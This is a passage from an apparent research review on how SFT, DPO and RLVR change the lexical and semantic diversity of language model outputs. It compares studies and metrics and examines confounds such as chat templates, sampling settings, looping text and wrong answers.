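The two measures disagree about SFT and preference-tuned models mostly because of how they score programs that crash, not how they represent meaning. Only embedding distance gives credit for these programs, which is why embeddings seem to get meaning wrong in the first two rows. When only valid programs count, both measures fall by similar amounts.

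The Olmo 3 results of Karouzos and colleagues are harder to interpret on the contested questions in PRISM. From the base model to the final Think model, embedding distance fell sharply, but NLI diversity fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. The final Instruct model had the same embedding distance as Think, 0.09, but an NLI diversity of 0.95. The Think model's answers were therefore very close together in embedding space, but its NLI score above 1 means they still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed.

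Embedding distance may overstate how much preference tuning narrows the range of views. Two answers about whether a country should abolish the monarchy could reach opposite conclusions but share a topic, a layout and most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings could be close together.

The other possible explanation is incoherence. For instance, the model might support the same position each time but get its facts wrong in different ways. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right, but their results on school maths problems show that incoherence is plausible. When they made the Think model answer without first writing out its reasoning, NLI diversity rose from 0.70 to 0.87, while embedding distance stayed at 0.05. Accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, and they attribute the extra contradictions to the model giving different wrong answers.

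On PRISM, a model judge picked the Think model's answers over the base model's about 94% of the time, so the individual answers were probably coherent. But answers that are good individually could still contradict each other on a factual detail.

The NLI result is also small enough to warrant caution. A score of 1.04 means the average probability of contradiction was only 0.04 higher than that of entailment. Matching sentences by position may have produced some of the apparent contradictions. Labelling the stance of each whole answer, as Lake and colleagues did for their disputed questions, would be a more direct test.

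The two measures can move in opposite directions. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.15 in Think, while NLI diversity rose from 0.68 to 0.85. Whether meaning narrowed on Alpaca therefore depends on the measure used.

### Comparing the size of two falls

Even if both metrics were perfect, we would need a common scale to say that diversity of wording fell more than diversity of meaning. EAD and embedding distance both usually lie between 0 and 1, but a drop of 0.1 in one isn't equivalent to a drop of 0.1 in the other.

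Percentage change is the simplest way to compare the metrics, but the same edit can change them by very different percentages. Zhang and colleagues took sets of four sentences and replaced two sentences in each set with paraphrases of the other two. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell by 2%, reversed Self-BLEU by 19% and average embedding distance by 25%. The average distance from each sentence to its nearest neighbour, calculated from the same embeddings, fell by 85%.

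Percentage changes also make sense only when a metric has a meaningful zero. The lowest possible Vendi Score is 1, so the drop from 3.4 to 1.8 in the Olmo 3 averages is 47% if measured from zero, but 67% if measured from that minimum. NLI diversity can be negative in Stasaski and Hearst's version, so the largest OPT model's fall from 0.06 to −1.54 would be a meaningless drop of more than 2,600%.

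Standardized effect sizes avoid the problem of zero by dividing each change by the spread of the scores, but this can make a tiny change look large if the scores barely vary. In Shypula and colleagues' creative-writing tests, one eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, prompted without examples, rose from 98.5 to 99.1 out of 100 on EAD between SFT and RL, while the judge's rating of how much its stories differ fell from 60 to 25. Yet the standardized effects they report for creative writing are similar in size, at +3.60 for EAD and −4.67 for the judge's ratings.

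A third option is to compare each score with that of human writers on the same task. The three methods can disagree about which loss is larger, as in this invented example:

| | Wording (EAD) | Meaning (embedding distance) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Preference-tuned model | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Standard deviation across prompts | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Human writers | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Percentage change | −25% | −40% |
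| Standardized effect size | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| Tuned model compared with humans | −20% | −4% |

Preference tuning reduced variety in meaning more than variety in wording when measured by percentage change, but less when measured by effect size. The tuned model's wording is less varied than that of human writers. Its meaning is still almost as varied as theirs, because the SFT model started well above the human level.

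A human baseline is often the easiest of the three to interpret, but it depends on who the humans were and what they were doing. Guo and colleagues found that models' stories had less of all three types of diversity than people's stories. In dialogue, however, the models had more varied vocabulary and meaning than the human reference lines, which came from conversations scripted for English learners and kept to everyday topics and simple words.

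Diversity scores also depend on which texts are compared. *emb-diversity* (2026), which introduces a measurement tool, compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an encoder meant to represent meaning, the average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With an encoder meant to represent style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. Scores from different encoders can't be compared directly, but relative to the human baseline on each, the models' essays were much less varied in style and about as varied in meaning. The near tie in meaning may be mostly due to the mix of topics, because essays on different topics are far apart in meaning whoever writes them.

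## Which outputs are compared and which are counted

Even with a fixed metric, a study's result can depend on which outputs are compared. Researchers have to decide whether to pool answers to different prompts, which earlier model to compare the tuned one with, how to prompt and sample both, and whether to count wrong answers. Some of these choices only change the size of the apparent loss of diversity, but others can turn it into an apparent gain.

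### One prompt at a time or all together

Suppose one prompt asks for a story about a lighthouse and another for a story about a bakery. Before tuning, a model is equally likely to write a ghost story or a love story for either prompt. After tuning, it always writes the ghost story for the lighthouse and the love story for the bakery. A pair of stories scores 1 if the plots differ and 0 if they match.

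| Average score | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Two stories for the same prompt (per-input) | 0.5 | 0 |
| One story for each prompt (across-input) | 0.5 | 1 |

Tuning removed all variety in plot by the per-input measure but doubled it by the across-input measure. The same can happen with wording. If the tuned model uses nautical terms in the lighthouse story and baking terms in the other, the pool contains a wider range of words, even if the model would write each story identically every time.

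Kirk and colleagues calculated both measures and found a large loss per input but a small one across inputs. Guo and colleagues calculated only the across-input measure, with one story for each of 10,000 prompts. Their vocabulary score used 40,000 n-grams of each length, about four per story on average, so it mostly reflects how much different stories share words. A rise in that score is not evidence that the tuned models would vary their words if given the same prompt again.

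But pooling can't fully explain why the two studies disagree about vocabulary. Karouzos and colleagues sampled sixteen stories per prompt from Olmo 3 and still found more varied wording and less varied meaning after tuning, as Guo and colleagues did across prompts. Kirk's and Guo's studies also differ in task, sampling temperature (1.0 for Kirk's summaries and 0.6 for Guo's stories) and the model they started from.

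### The starting point

Comparing the preference-tuned model with the SFT model comes closer to isolating the effect of preference tuning than comparing it with the base model, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. The table shows Olmo 3 Instruct's scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with sixteen answers per problem.

| Stage | EAD | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.45 | 0.17 |
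| After SFT | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| After DPO | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| After RLVR | 0.36 | 0.08 |

From the base model to the DPO model, wording became slightly more varied and meaning became less varied. From SFT to DPO, both became more varied. From either the base or the SFT model to the finished one, both became less varied. One line of models on one task therefore shows three of the four possible patterns, depending on which two models are compared. The step from base to SFT also includes the SFT training of Olmo 3 Think, because Instruct's SFT started from the SFT version of that model, not from the base model.

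The percentage lost at each stage also depends on the score it is measured against. On the contested questions in PRISM, Instruct's embedding distance was 0.408 for the base model, 0.141 after SFT and 0.096 after DPO. The drop during DPO is 11% of the base model's score but 32% of the SFT model's. Karouzos and colleagues report every stage's loss as a percentage of the base score, which makes a late stage's loss look small if an earlier stage has already removed most of the variety.

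For stories, wording still becomes more varied and meaning less varied when the comparison starts after SFT rather than before it, but the increase in wording variety is much smaller. In Think, SFT raised EAD from 0.23 to 0.73, and DPO then raised it to 0.83. Embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.24 during SFT and to 0.21 during DPO. DPO had similar effects in Instruct, where EAD rose from 0.72 to 0.80 and embedding distance fell from 0.28 to 0.23.

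Guo and colleagues likewise found that DPO raised the lexical diversity of stories by an earlier OLMo model, although SFT had barely changed it. Using a base model as the starting point therefore doesn't explain why their vocabulary results differ from Kirk's. They suggest the difference in task, which is a more likely reason.

### Length and repetition

EAD adjusts for length, but it does not correct for a model that gets stuck repeating the same sentences. The table compares two invented sets of sixteen answers, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each answer has 500 tokens in one set and 20,000 tokens, most of them repeated text, in the other.

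| | Short, varied answers | Long, looping answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 8,000 | 320,000 |
| Different bigrams | 6,000 | 16,000 |
| Expected number | 7,688 | 95,924 |
| Plain ratio of different bigrams to tokens | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| EAD | 0.78 | 0.17 |

The looping answers contain more than twice as many different bigrams, but their EAD is less than a quarter of the other set's. If the base model loops and the tuned model doesn't, EAD will rise after tuning even if the tuned model's wording is no richer.

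A long text without repetition would not have this effect. Karouzos and colleagues use the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary in the formula for n-grams of every length, so the expected number of distinct n-grams can never exceed 100,000 in this example. A long, varied text can easily contain more distinct bigrams than that. Its score would then exceed 1, but they cap scores at 1.

Loops could explain the base model's low EAD of 0.23 on stories in Olmo 3. Each output could run to 32,768 tokens, which left enough room for long loops. The base model's stories were also far apart in embedding space, so they probably shared few long phrases, and most of the repetition was probably inside single stories. The six RL-Zero models, which also skipped SFT, had low scores too, between 0.29 and 0.40. This evidence is indirect, since the paper doesn't report how often the models looped.

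The looping set in the table is too extreme to be typical. Stories averaged 704 words across the thirteen models, so no single model can have averaged more than about 9,150 words (13 × 704). But milder loops would be enough. Sixteen stories of 2,000 tokens that each start repeating after 400 tokens would contain about 6,400 different bigrams, if the stories shared none. The expected number is 27,385, which gives an EAD of 0.23.

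Karouzos and colleagues conclude in an appendix that output length doesn't explain which models or tasks have the most diversity. They note that answers to GSM8K and TruthfulQA have almost the same average length (137 and 142 words) but very different embedding distances (0.13 and 0.26). This is reasonable evidence that length doesn't drive the differences in embedding distance between tasks. Loops could still be the cause of the low EAD, because the appendix doesn't cover EAD and its lengths are averages over all thirteen models. One could test this by counting how many of the base model's stories reached the token limit, or by calculating EAD on only the first few hundred tokens of each story.

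If loops are the cause, EAD on stories rose mostly because SFT taught the model to finish a story without repeating itself. The smaller rise from SFT to DPO is harder to explain this way, unless the SFT models still looped sometimes.

Guo and colleagues drew a fixed number of n-grams, which removes the effect of length but not of loops. If a third of a model's text consists of loops, about a third of the n-grams drawn at random from it will come from those loops.

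Length can also make tuned models look less varied than they are. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse, not Short*, found that common diversity metrics favour shorter texts. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-2-7B write five-sentence stories, then paired the stories for DPO training, with the more diverse story in each pair preferred. The preferred stories averaged about 50 words shorter than the rejected ones when they used an existing selection method that ignores length. Requiring the paired stories to differ in length by no more than five words reduced the average difference to about one word.

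A model tuned on the first kind of pair could learn to write shorter answers rather than more varied ones, and its diversity would then appear to rise on a length-sensitive metric. If tuning instead makes answers much longer, as it did for Llama 2 Chat, the plain ratio of different words to total words would make them look repetitive. Deshpande and colleagues propose a diversity score that adjusts for length. A study could also report the average length of each model's answers, so that readers can see the direction of any bias.

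### Chat templates

Tuned models usually receive prompts in a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Base models are trained to continue plain text, so comparing a base model with a tuned one can mean changing the prompt format as well as the weights.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, measured the effect of format alone by giving the same models the same instructions with and without the template. They sampled ten answers to each of 512 prompts and measured embedding distance. These are the results for story prompts from WritingPrompts:

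| Model | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Across five models and nine tasks, diversity was higher without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. One exception was Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the task of writing a sentence containing given words. The effect also appears in Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which went through SFT only, so it doesn't depend on preference tuning. A study that compares a base model without a template to a tuned model with one could therefore attribute a loss of diversity to preference tuning when part of it comes from the template.

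Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only part of the variety. Yun and colleagues also found that the template lowered the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, especially early in an answer. They suggest that the layout of a conversation cues the model to keep to a narrow range of answers.

Some of the extra variety might come from worse answers, though variety can also be high without a loss of accuracy. Yun and colleagues separately fine-tuned a small Llama model with the template and then removed it at test time. Embedding distance on stories rose from 0.42 to 0.55, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39% to 24%. A reward model also scored the answers written with the template higher on a set of general questions. When they fine-tuned and tested the same model without a template, embedding distance was 0.53 and accuracy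 was 44%. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from the mismatch between training and testing.

The study mainly measures meaning, so it offers less evidence about wording. In one task, writing news items, answers also varied more in length and number of sentences without the template, which suggests that the template restricts both form and content.

### Sampling settings

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every Olmo 3 model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. (Top-p limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up that share of the probability.) They also tested the base model at its recommended settings, a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7. Using the same settings for all models isolates the effect of the weights, while the recommended settings are closer to how people would use the base model. The choice of settings has little effect on embedding distance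 but affects EAD considerably.

| EAD | Base, recommended settings | Base, shared settings | Think, shared settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Geometry problems | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

On TruthfulQA, tuning appears to make wording about a third more varied when the base model uses the shared settings, but to leave it unchanged when the base model uses its recommended settings. On the geometry problems, variety in wording rises with the shared settings but falls slightly with the recommended ones. On stories and PRISM, the rise is smaller with the recommended settings but still large.

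Embedding distance falls from base to Think on all four tasks with both the shared and the recommended settings. On TruthfulQA, it falls from 0.35 to 0.08 with the shared settings and from 0.45 to 0.08 with the recommended ones. Averaged over all fifteen tasks, the shared settings lowered the base model's EAD by 18% and its embedding distance by 11%. The fall in embedding distance is therefore a much more robust finding than the increase in varied wording.

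The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, because the higher-temperature setting also used a lower top-p. The higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, but the lower top-p removes more of them.

### Wrong answers

A base model that makes many different mistakes will look more varied than a tuned model that makes few. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a real narrowing on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They calculated embedding distance once for all sixteen answers to a prompt (Dₐ) and once for the correct ones alone (D꜀), which requires at least two correct answers. The part of the loss that remains among correct answers is

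share of real narrowing = (fall in D꜀) / (fall in Dₐ)

The rest comes from removing errors. When eight of sixteen answers are correct, only 28 of the 120 pairs compare two correct answers, so errors can strongly affect the overall average.

They report that real narrowing makes up 83% of the loss on IFEval, 57% to 64% on maths problems, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. IFEval tests whether answers obey instructions about format, while MBPP and HumanEval are sets of programming problems. Some of these shares don't match the paper's scores. The table shows the scores for the base model and the finished Instruct model, and the shares calculated from them.

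| Task | Dₐ, base to Instruct | D꜀, base to Instruct | Share from these scores | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
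| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The largest mismatch is on MBPP. The reported 38% equals the share of the loss that comes from removing errors, so the two parts may have been swapped. The Think model's scores give 65% for real narrowing, close to Instruct's 62%, so most of the loss on MBPP appears to be real narrowing, as it is on the maths problems.

The low share on HumanEval is unreliable for a different reason. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in sixteen attempts, while Instruct solved 98%. The base model's D꜀ therefore comes from at most 23 problems, presumably easy ones. Easy problems may have fewer good solutions, which would make the base model's correct answers look alike and hide some of the narrowing. The comparison on GSM8K is fairer because both models solved about 95% of its problems at least once.

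The high share on IFEval is easier to explain. An answer counts as correct if it follows the format instructions, whatever else it contains. Removing incorrect answers hardly changed the base model's embedding distance, so most of the loss was bound to remain.

Counting wrong answers can also hide a lack of variety among correct ones. One RL-Zero model, trained on code with RLVR alone, got about two thirds of its HumanEval attempts right. Its embedding distance over all answers was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41. Among correct answers, the distance was 0.07, lower than Instruct's 0.09.

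This split uses embedding distance, so it doesn't show whether wording narrows among correct answers. For programs, Karouzos and colleagues provide a separate comparison of form and content. They measured differences in program structure and the distance between embeddings from UniXcoder, a model trained on code, in both cases for correct programs only. The results for Instruct are:

| Stage | HumanEval, structure | HumanEval, embeddings | MBPP, structure | MBPP, embeddings |
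|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| After SFT | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| After DPO | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| After RLVR | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

On MBPP, embedding distance and structural variety both fell from the base model to the finished model. From SFT to the finished model, embedding distance fell on both tasks while structural variety stayed about the same. During DPO alone, structural variety rose as embedding distance fell, except in Think, where both rose.

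"Content" is also narrower here than in the tasks without a set purpose. Correct programs for one problem must all pass the same tests, so they do nearly the same thing, and their embeddings can reflect only differences in approach or in how the code is written.

This split can't be made for stories or contested questions, because they have no answer key. Those are also the tasks where EAD rose most sharply while embedding distance fell. A model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time, so some of the lost variety probably came from poor stories. Nobody has measured how much.

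## How the task and the training stage change the pattern

The studies may disagree about wording and meaning partly because they cover different cases. Researchers asked models for summaries, programs, essays and stories, and they compared tuned models with base models in some studies and with SFT models in others. The table lists the main comparisons. "Higher" and "lower" describe the later model's diversity relative to the earlier model's, and a dash means the study has no such measure.

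| Study | Task | Comparison | Pooling | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Reddit summaries | SFT to PPO | Per input | Lower | – | Lower |
| Karouzos and colleagues on Llama 3.1 | News summaries | SFT on Reddit data to five tuning methods | Per input | Lower | – | Lower |
| Padmakumar and He | Essays written with a model's help | GPT-3 to InstructGPT | Across essays | Slightly lower | – | Lower |
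| Gude and colleagues | Openings of news articles | Older base models to newer tuned ones | Across inputs | Lower | Lower | – |
| Shypula and colleagues | Programs with no set purpose | SFT to preference-tuned | Per input | Lower | Lower | Higher if quality counts, lower among valid programs |
| Shypula and colleagues | Stories | Base or SFT to preference-tuned | Per input | Higher | – | Lower, but higher if quality counts |
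| Guo and colleagues | Stories | Base to instruction-tuned | Across inputs | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Karouzos and colleagues on Olmo 3 | Stories | Base to finished model | Per input | Higher | – | Lower |
| Karouzos and colleagues on Olmo 3 | Reddit summaries | Base to finished model | Per input | Higher | – | Lower |
| Karouzos and colleagues on Olmo 3 | MBPP programming problems | Base to finished model | Per input | Lower | Lower among correct programs | Lower |

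The results for stories agree, even though the studies pooled their outputs differently. The results for summaries conflict on wording.

### Agreement on stories

The agreement on stories is easy to miss because Shypula and colleagues emphasize effective semantic diversity, which rose. They also published the model judge's ratings, not adjusted for quality, of how much two stories differ in concept and theme. The table gives their effect sizes for stories written from 100 WritingPrompts prompts. EAD is calculated here from four-word sequences.

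| Comparison, stories | Judged quality | EAD | Judged difference | Difference weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | +2.19 | +2.53 | −2.61 | +1.66 |
| Base to preference-tuned | +2.18 | +1.34 | −4.58 | +1.53 |
| SFT to DPO | +1.52 | +1.12 | −1.61 | +0.96 |
| SFT to RL | +5.79 | +3.60 | −4.67 | +2.76 |
| DPO to RL | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.40 | +0.59 |

Preference-tuned models wrote stories with more varied wording than base models did, but the stories were more alike in concept and theme. Guo and colleagues found the same two changes using embeddings, as did Karouzos and colleagues. Diversity of meaning increases only when it is weighted by quality.

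Since the weighted score counts quality twice, better stories can outweigh a large loss of variety. When the judged difference falls from 60 to 25, as in one Tulu 3 model, quality has to rise by a factor of √(60/25), or about 1.55, to keep the weighted score unchanged. From SFT to RL, the weighted score rose in eight of the nine pairs of models and fell slightly in the other, where quality did not rise enough. These counts are inferred from the reported p-value of 0.008.

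The gain also depends on the judge's quality ratings, and Tutone and colleagues found that such ratings can be unreliable. The fall in judged difference is the better guide to whether the stories grew more alike, because it doesn't depend on those ratings.

SFT alone produced the same pattern of more varied wording and more similar stories, and preference tuning added to it. EAD rose and judged difference fell from SFT to DPO, and Karouzos and colleagues found the same in both the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3. Poor base-model output therefore can't explain the whole pattern on stories, although the increase in EAD may be small in absolute terms, as it was in that Tulu 3 model.

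### Programs and summaries

Shypula and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that the task matters, because they used the same models and lexical measure, EAD, for stories and programs. The effect on EAD was +1.48 for stories and −0.83 for programs when comparing preference-tuned models with SFT models, and +1.34 and −0.77 when comparing them with base models. Much of the lost variety in programs came from code that didn't run, but the results still show that the same models can become more varied in wording on one task and less varied on another.

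The freedom each task allows may explain the contrast. Different sentences can tell the same plot, so a reward for vivid prose could enrich the vocabulary of stories even as most stories come to share one popular plot. Python has few keywords and strong conventions, so a reward for clean code pushes programs towards the same structures. Programs with the same structure can still do different things, because changing one operator changes the result.

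A summary takes its names and facts from the source text, which limits both its wording and its content. If tuned summaries all select the same facts, they will also share the words for those facts. No study has tested these explanations directly.

The task seems less decisive in the Olmo 3 results. The table gives EAD at each stage for eight of the fifteen tasks. CNN/DailyMail and XSum are both collections of news articles to summarize.

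| EAD | Base | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RLVR | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Reddit summaries | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
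| XSum summaries | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Programs (HumanEval) | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Programs (MBPP) | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The finished models' wording was more varied than the base model's on Reddit and CNN/DailyMail summaries but less varied on XSum summaries. The base model's EAD predicts the direction of the change better than the type of task does. Both finished models scored higher than the base model on the eight tasks where its EAD was lowest, and lower on the three where it was highest (XSum, MBPP and HumanEval). If the base model's low scores come from text that loops, the apparent effect of the task partly reflects how often the base model loops on each one.

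Starting from the SFT models reduces this problem and isolates the effect of preference tuning. Across fifteen tasks and two versions of Olmo 3, EAD rose during DPO in 25 of 30 cases, including five of the six involving summaries and three of the four on HumanEval and MBPP. But DPO lowered the EAD of summaries on Llama 3.1, and Shypula and colleagues found that it lowered the EAD of programs. The task therefore can't be the only reason the studies disagree.

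Differences in training data may also affect the pattern. The preference data for Kirk's models and the Llama 3.1 models covered only summaries, and the models' summaries may have converged on the kind preferred in that one set of judgements. Olmo 3's preference data covered a broad mixture of prompts.

### What each stage changes

Guo and colleagues used stories to track how an earlier OLMo model changed from pretraining to DPO. SFT on Tulu v2, a general collection of instructions, had little effect on any of their three measures. DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of ranked answers, then made vocabulary more varied and grammar less varied. They suspect that these changes reflect the two datasets. If so, another preference dataset could move vocabulary and grammar in other directions.

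Lexical diversity started extremely high because an untrained model produces random words, fell sharply by the first checkpoint at 2 billion tokens, and then rose until pretraining ended without levelling off. Syntactic and semantic diversity levelled off early. Guo and colleagues conclude that more training enriches vocabulary at any stage, but in their own results SFT barely changed vocabulary.

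The two versions of Olmo 3 lose the most embedding distance at different training stages. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the fifteen tasks.

| Change in embedding distance | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model, so it raised the variety score, from 38% of the base model's to 62%. DPO then lowered it to 39%, so on average preference tuning removed almost all the variety that Instruct's SFT had restored.

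The averages also hide large differences between tasks. During DPO, Instruct lost 63 points on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what a program returns, but gained 21 points on GSM8K. On stories, it had already lost 49 points by the end of SFT and lost only 9 more during DPO.

When each task is counted separately, embedding distance fell after DPO in 26 of 30 cases. In 21 of those 26, EAD rose, so wording became more varied while meaning became less varied, a pattern that Karouzos and colleagues describe as a semantic collapse. In the other five, EAD fell in four and stayed the same in one. Both measures rose in the remaining four cases.

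During Think's DPO stage, NLI diversity, another measure of variety in meaning, rose on eight of the twelve tasks where Karouzos and colleagues measured it and fell only on GSM8K. On stories it rose from 1.13 to 1.18. Answers moved closer together in embedding space but contradicted one another more. For Instruct, NLI diversity rose on six tasks, fell on five and stayed level on one. DPO therefore seems to have made answers more alike in topic and overall content without reducing every kind of variety in meaning.

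Results from other OLMo models make it less clear which stage matters most. Khoriaty and colleagues found that most of the drop in their surprise score for OLMo-2 came during SFT. They generated at most 100 tokens per answer, so their result mainly concerns how answers begin. If tuned answers share a stock opening but differ later, the score would overstate the loss of variety.

### Training data as an explanation

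Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the data each model was trained on. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

They argue that after Think's narrow SFT, the preferred and rejected answers in each DPO pair resemble what the model already writes, so DPO has little to change. Instruct's answers are more varied before DPO, so DPO has a larger number of unusual answers to make less likely.

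The argument fits the averages, but the two versions differ in more than the number of sources. Instruct's SFT data leaves out written reasoning and adds examples of calling external tools. Instruct's starting point also matters, because a model that had lost so much variety might regain some from further training on almost any new data. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge this.

The preference data differs too. Think's DPO used about 200,000 pairs and Instruct's about 260,000, including pairs from longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Instruct may have lost more variety during DPO because of those extra pairs, not because of how much variety SFT left. Nobody has run a controlled test for Olmo 3, which would train copies of one base model on SFT data from two, five or ten sources, then give every copy the same preference data.

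Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out reasoning narrows the Think models' answers by making the models answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover on any task. Their scores support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. When the finished Think model answered immediately, embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit summaries and from 0.09 to 0.22 on CNN/DailyMail.

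The extra variety in summaries came with worse quality and less varied wording. The share of Reddit summaries that a judge preferred to the human-written ones fell from 38% to 13%, and EAD, a measure of variety in wording, fell from 0.78 to 0.56. The summaries may have differed from one another because they went wrong in different ways. Even so, the claim that the narrowing lies entirely in the model's weights is too strong for summaries.

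### Story continuations at a larger scale

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, followed a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model through all four stages. They cut human-written stories at 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of their length and had each version write five continuations. The stories came from three sources:

- 3,023 were professional fiction from *The New Yorker*.
- 230 came from writers who followed prompts in guided workshops.
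- 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

Their measure of meaning concerns movement within one story. They converted each sentence to an embedding, measured the distance from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of these jumps by their mean:

CV = σ / μ

A story with jumps of 1, 1, 1 and 5 has a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1.73 and a CV of 0.87. It stays on one subject and then changes abruptly. A story with four jumps of 2 covers the same total distance in equal steps and has a CV of 0.

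Real stories score much lower because the jumps between their sentences are similar in size. For the *New Yorker* stories, the human endings averaged about 0.105. The base model's endings scored 8% lower than that, the SFT model's 15% lower, and the finished model's 22% lower. DPO and RLVR together therefore evened out the jumps about as much as SFT did.

The CV result adds to the evidence about story structure, but it doesn't confirm the fall in embedding distance between stories that Guo and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues found. A model could write five endings with five different plots and still move through each one at an even pace.

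A classifier also labelled the emotion of each sentence. After tuning, the share of sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity fell, and the share of neutral sentences rose. These three emotions accounted for about 41% of sentences in the human *New Yorker* texts, compared with 26% in the workshop stories and 23% on StoryStar. Tuned continuations moved furthest from the *New Yorker* texts, where these emotions were most common.

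Li and colleagues measured style with embeddings designed to ignore content. Variation between stories shrank, and the finished model wrote in nearly the same style whatever the source. The difference in style between the three sources was over 90% smaller in its continuations than in the human texts. Part of that reduction may already exist in the base model, because the figure compares the finished model with people.

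A model can use a wider range of words while keeping the same tone and sentence patterns, so the narrower style is consistent with the richer vocabulary that other studies found in stories.

The step from base to SFT also changed the prompt. The base model received only the start of the story, while the tuned versions received an instruction in a chat template. All the tuned versions shared that format, so the changes after SFT are better evidence of the effect of training.

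### RLVR without preference judgements

The six RL-Zero models in Olmo 3 show the effect of RLVR without SFT or DPO. They kept an average of 93% of the base model's embedding distance. But their stories improved little, winning only about half of their comparisons with the base model's, so these results are not evidence that RLVR could improve stories without reducing variety.

The type of reward made some difference. The RL-Zero model trained to follow format instructions kept 99% of the base model's embedding distance on average, while the main model trained on code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that stricter rewards leave fewer acceptable answers.

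RLVR, applied after DPO, made wording more uniform. EAD fell on all fifteen tasks in Instruct and on twelve in Think. Embedding distance also fell on most tasks in Instruct, but it rose slightly on thirteen in Think. Karouzos and colleagues interpret the Think result to mean that RLVR standardized wording while broadening content.

NLI diversity doesn't support that interpretation, since in Think's last stage it fell on nine of twelve tasks and rose on only two. Most of the rises in embedding distance were small, such as the one from 0.089 to 0.091 on PRISM. The evidence that wording became more uniform is therefore stronger than the evidence that content became broader.

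Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, tested RLVR's effect on wording and meaning more directly. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and divided each solution into steps. A language model then merged steps with the same mathematical content. This produced a tree for each problem, in which solutions share a path until their reasoning diverges.

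At a branching point, they took one step as a reference and compared it with two alternatives. One had the same mathematical meaning in different words or notation, and the other took a different mathematical approach. For each pair, they measured how evenly a model divides its preference:

H = −P₁ log P₁ − P₂ log P₂

P₁ and P₂ are the two steps' shares of preference. They come from each step's average log-probability per token, so that long steps don't score low just because they are long. H is highest, at 0.69, when the model has no preference, and falls as the preference gets stronger.

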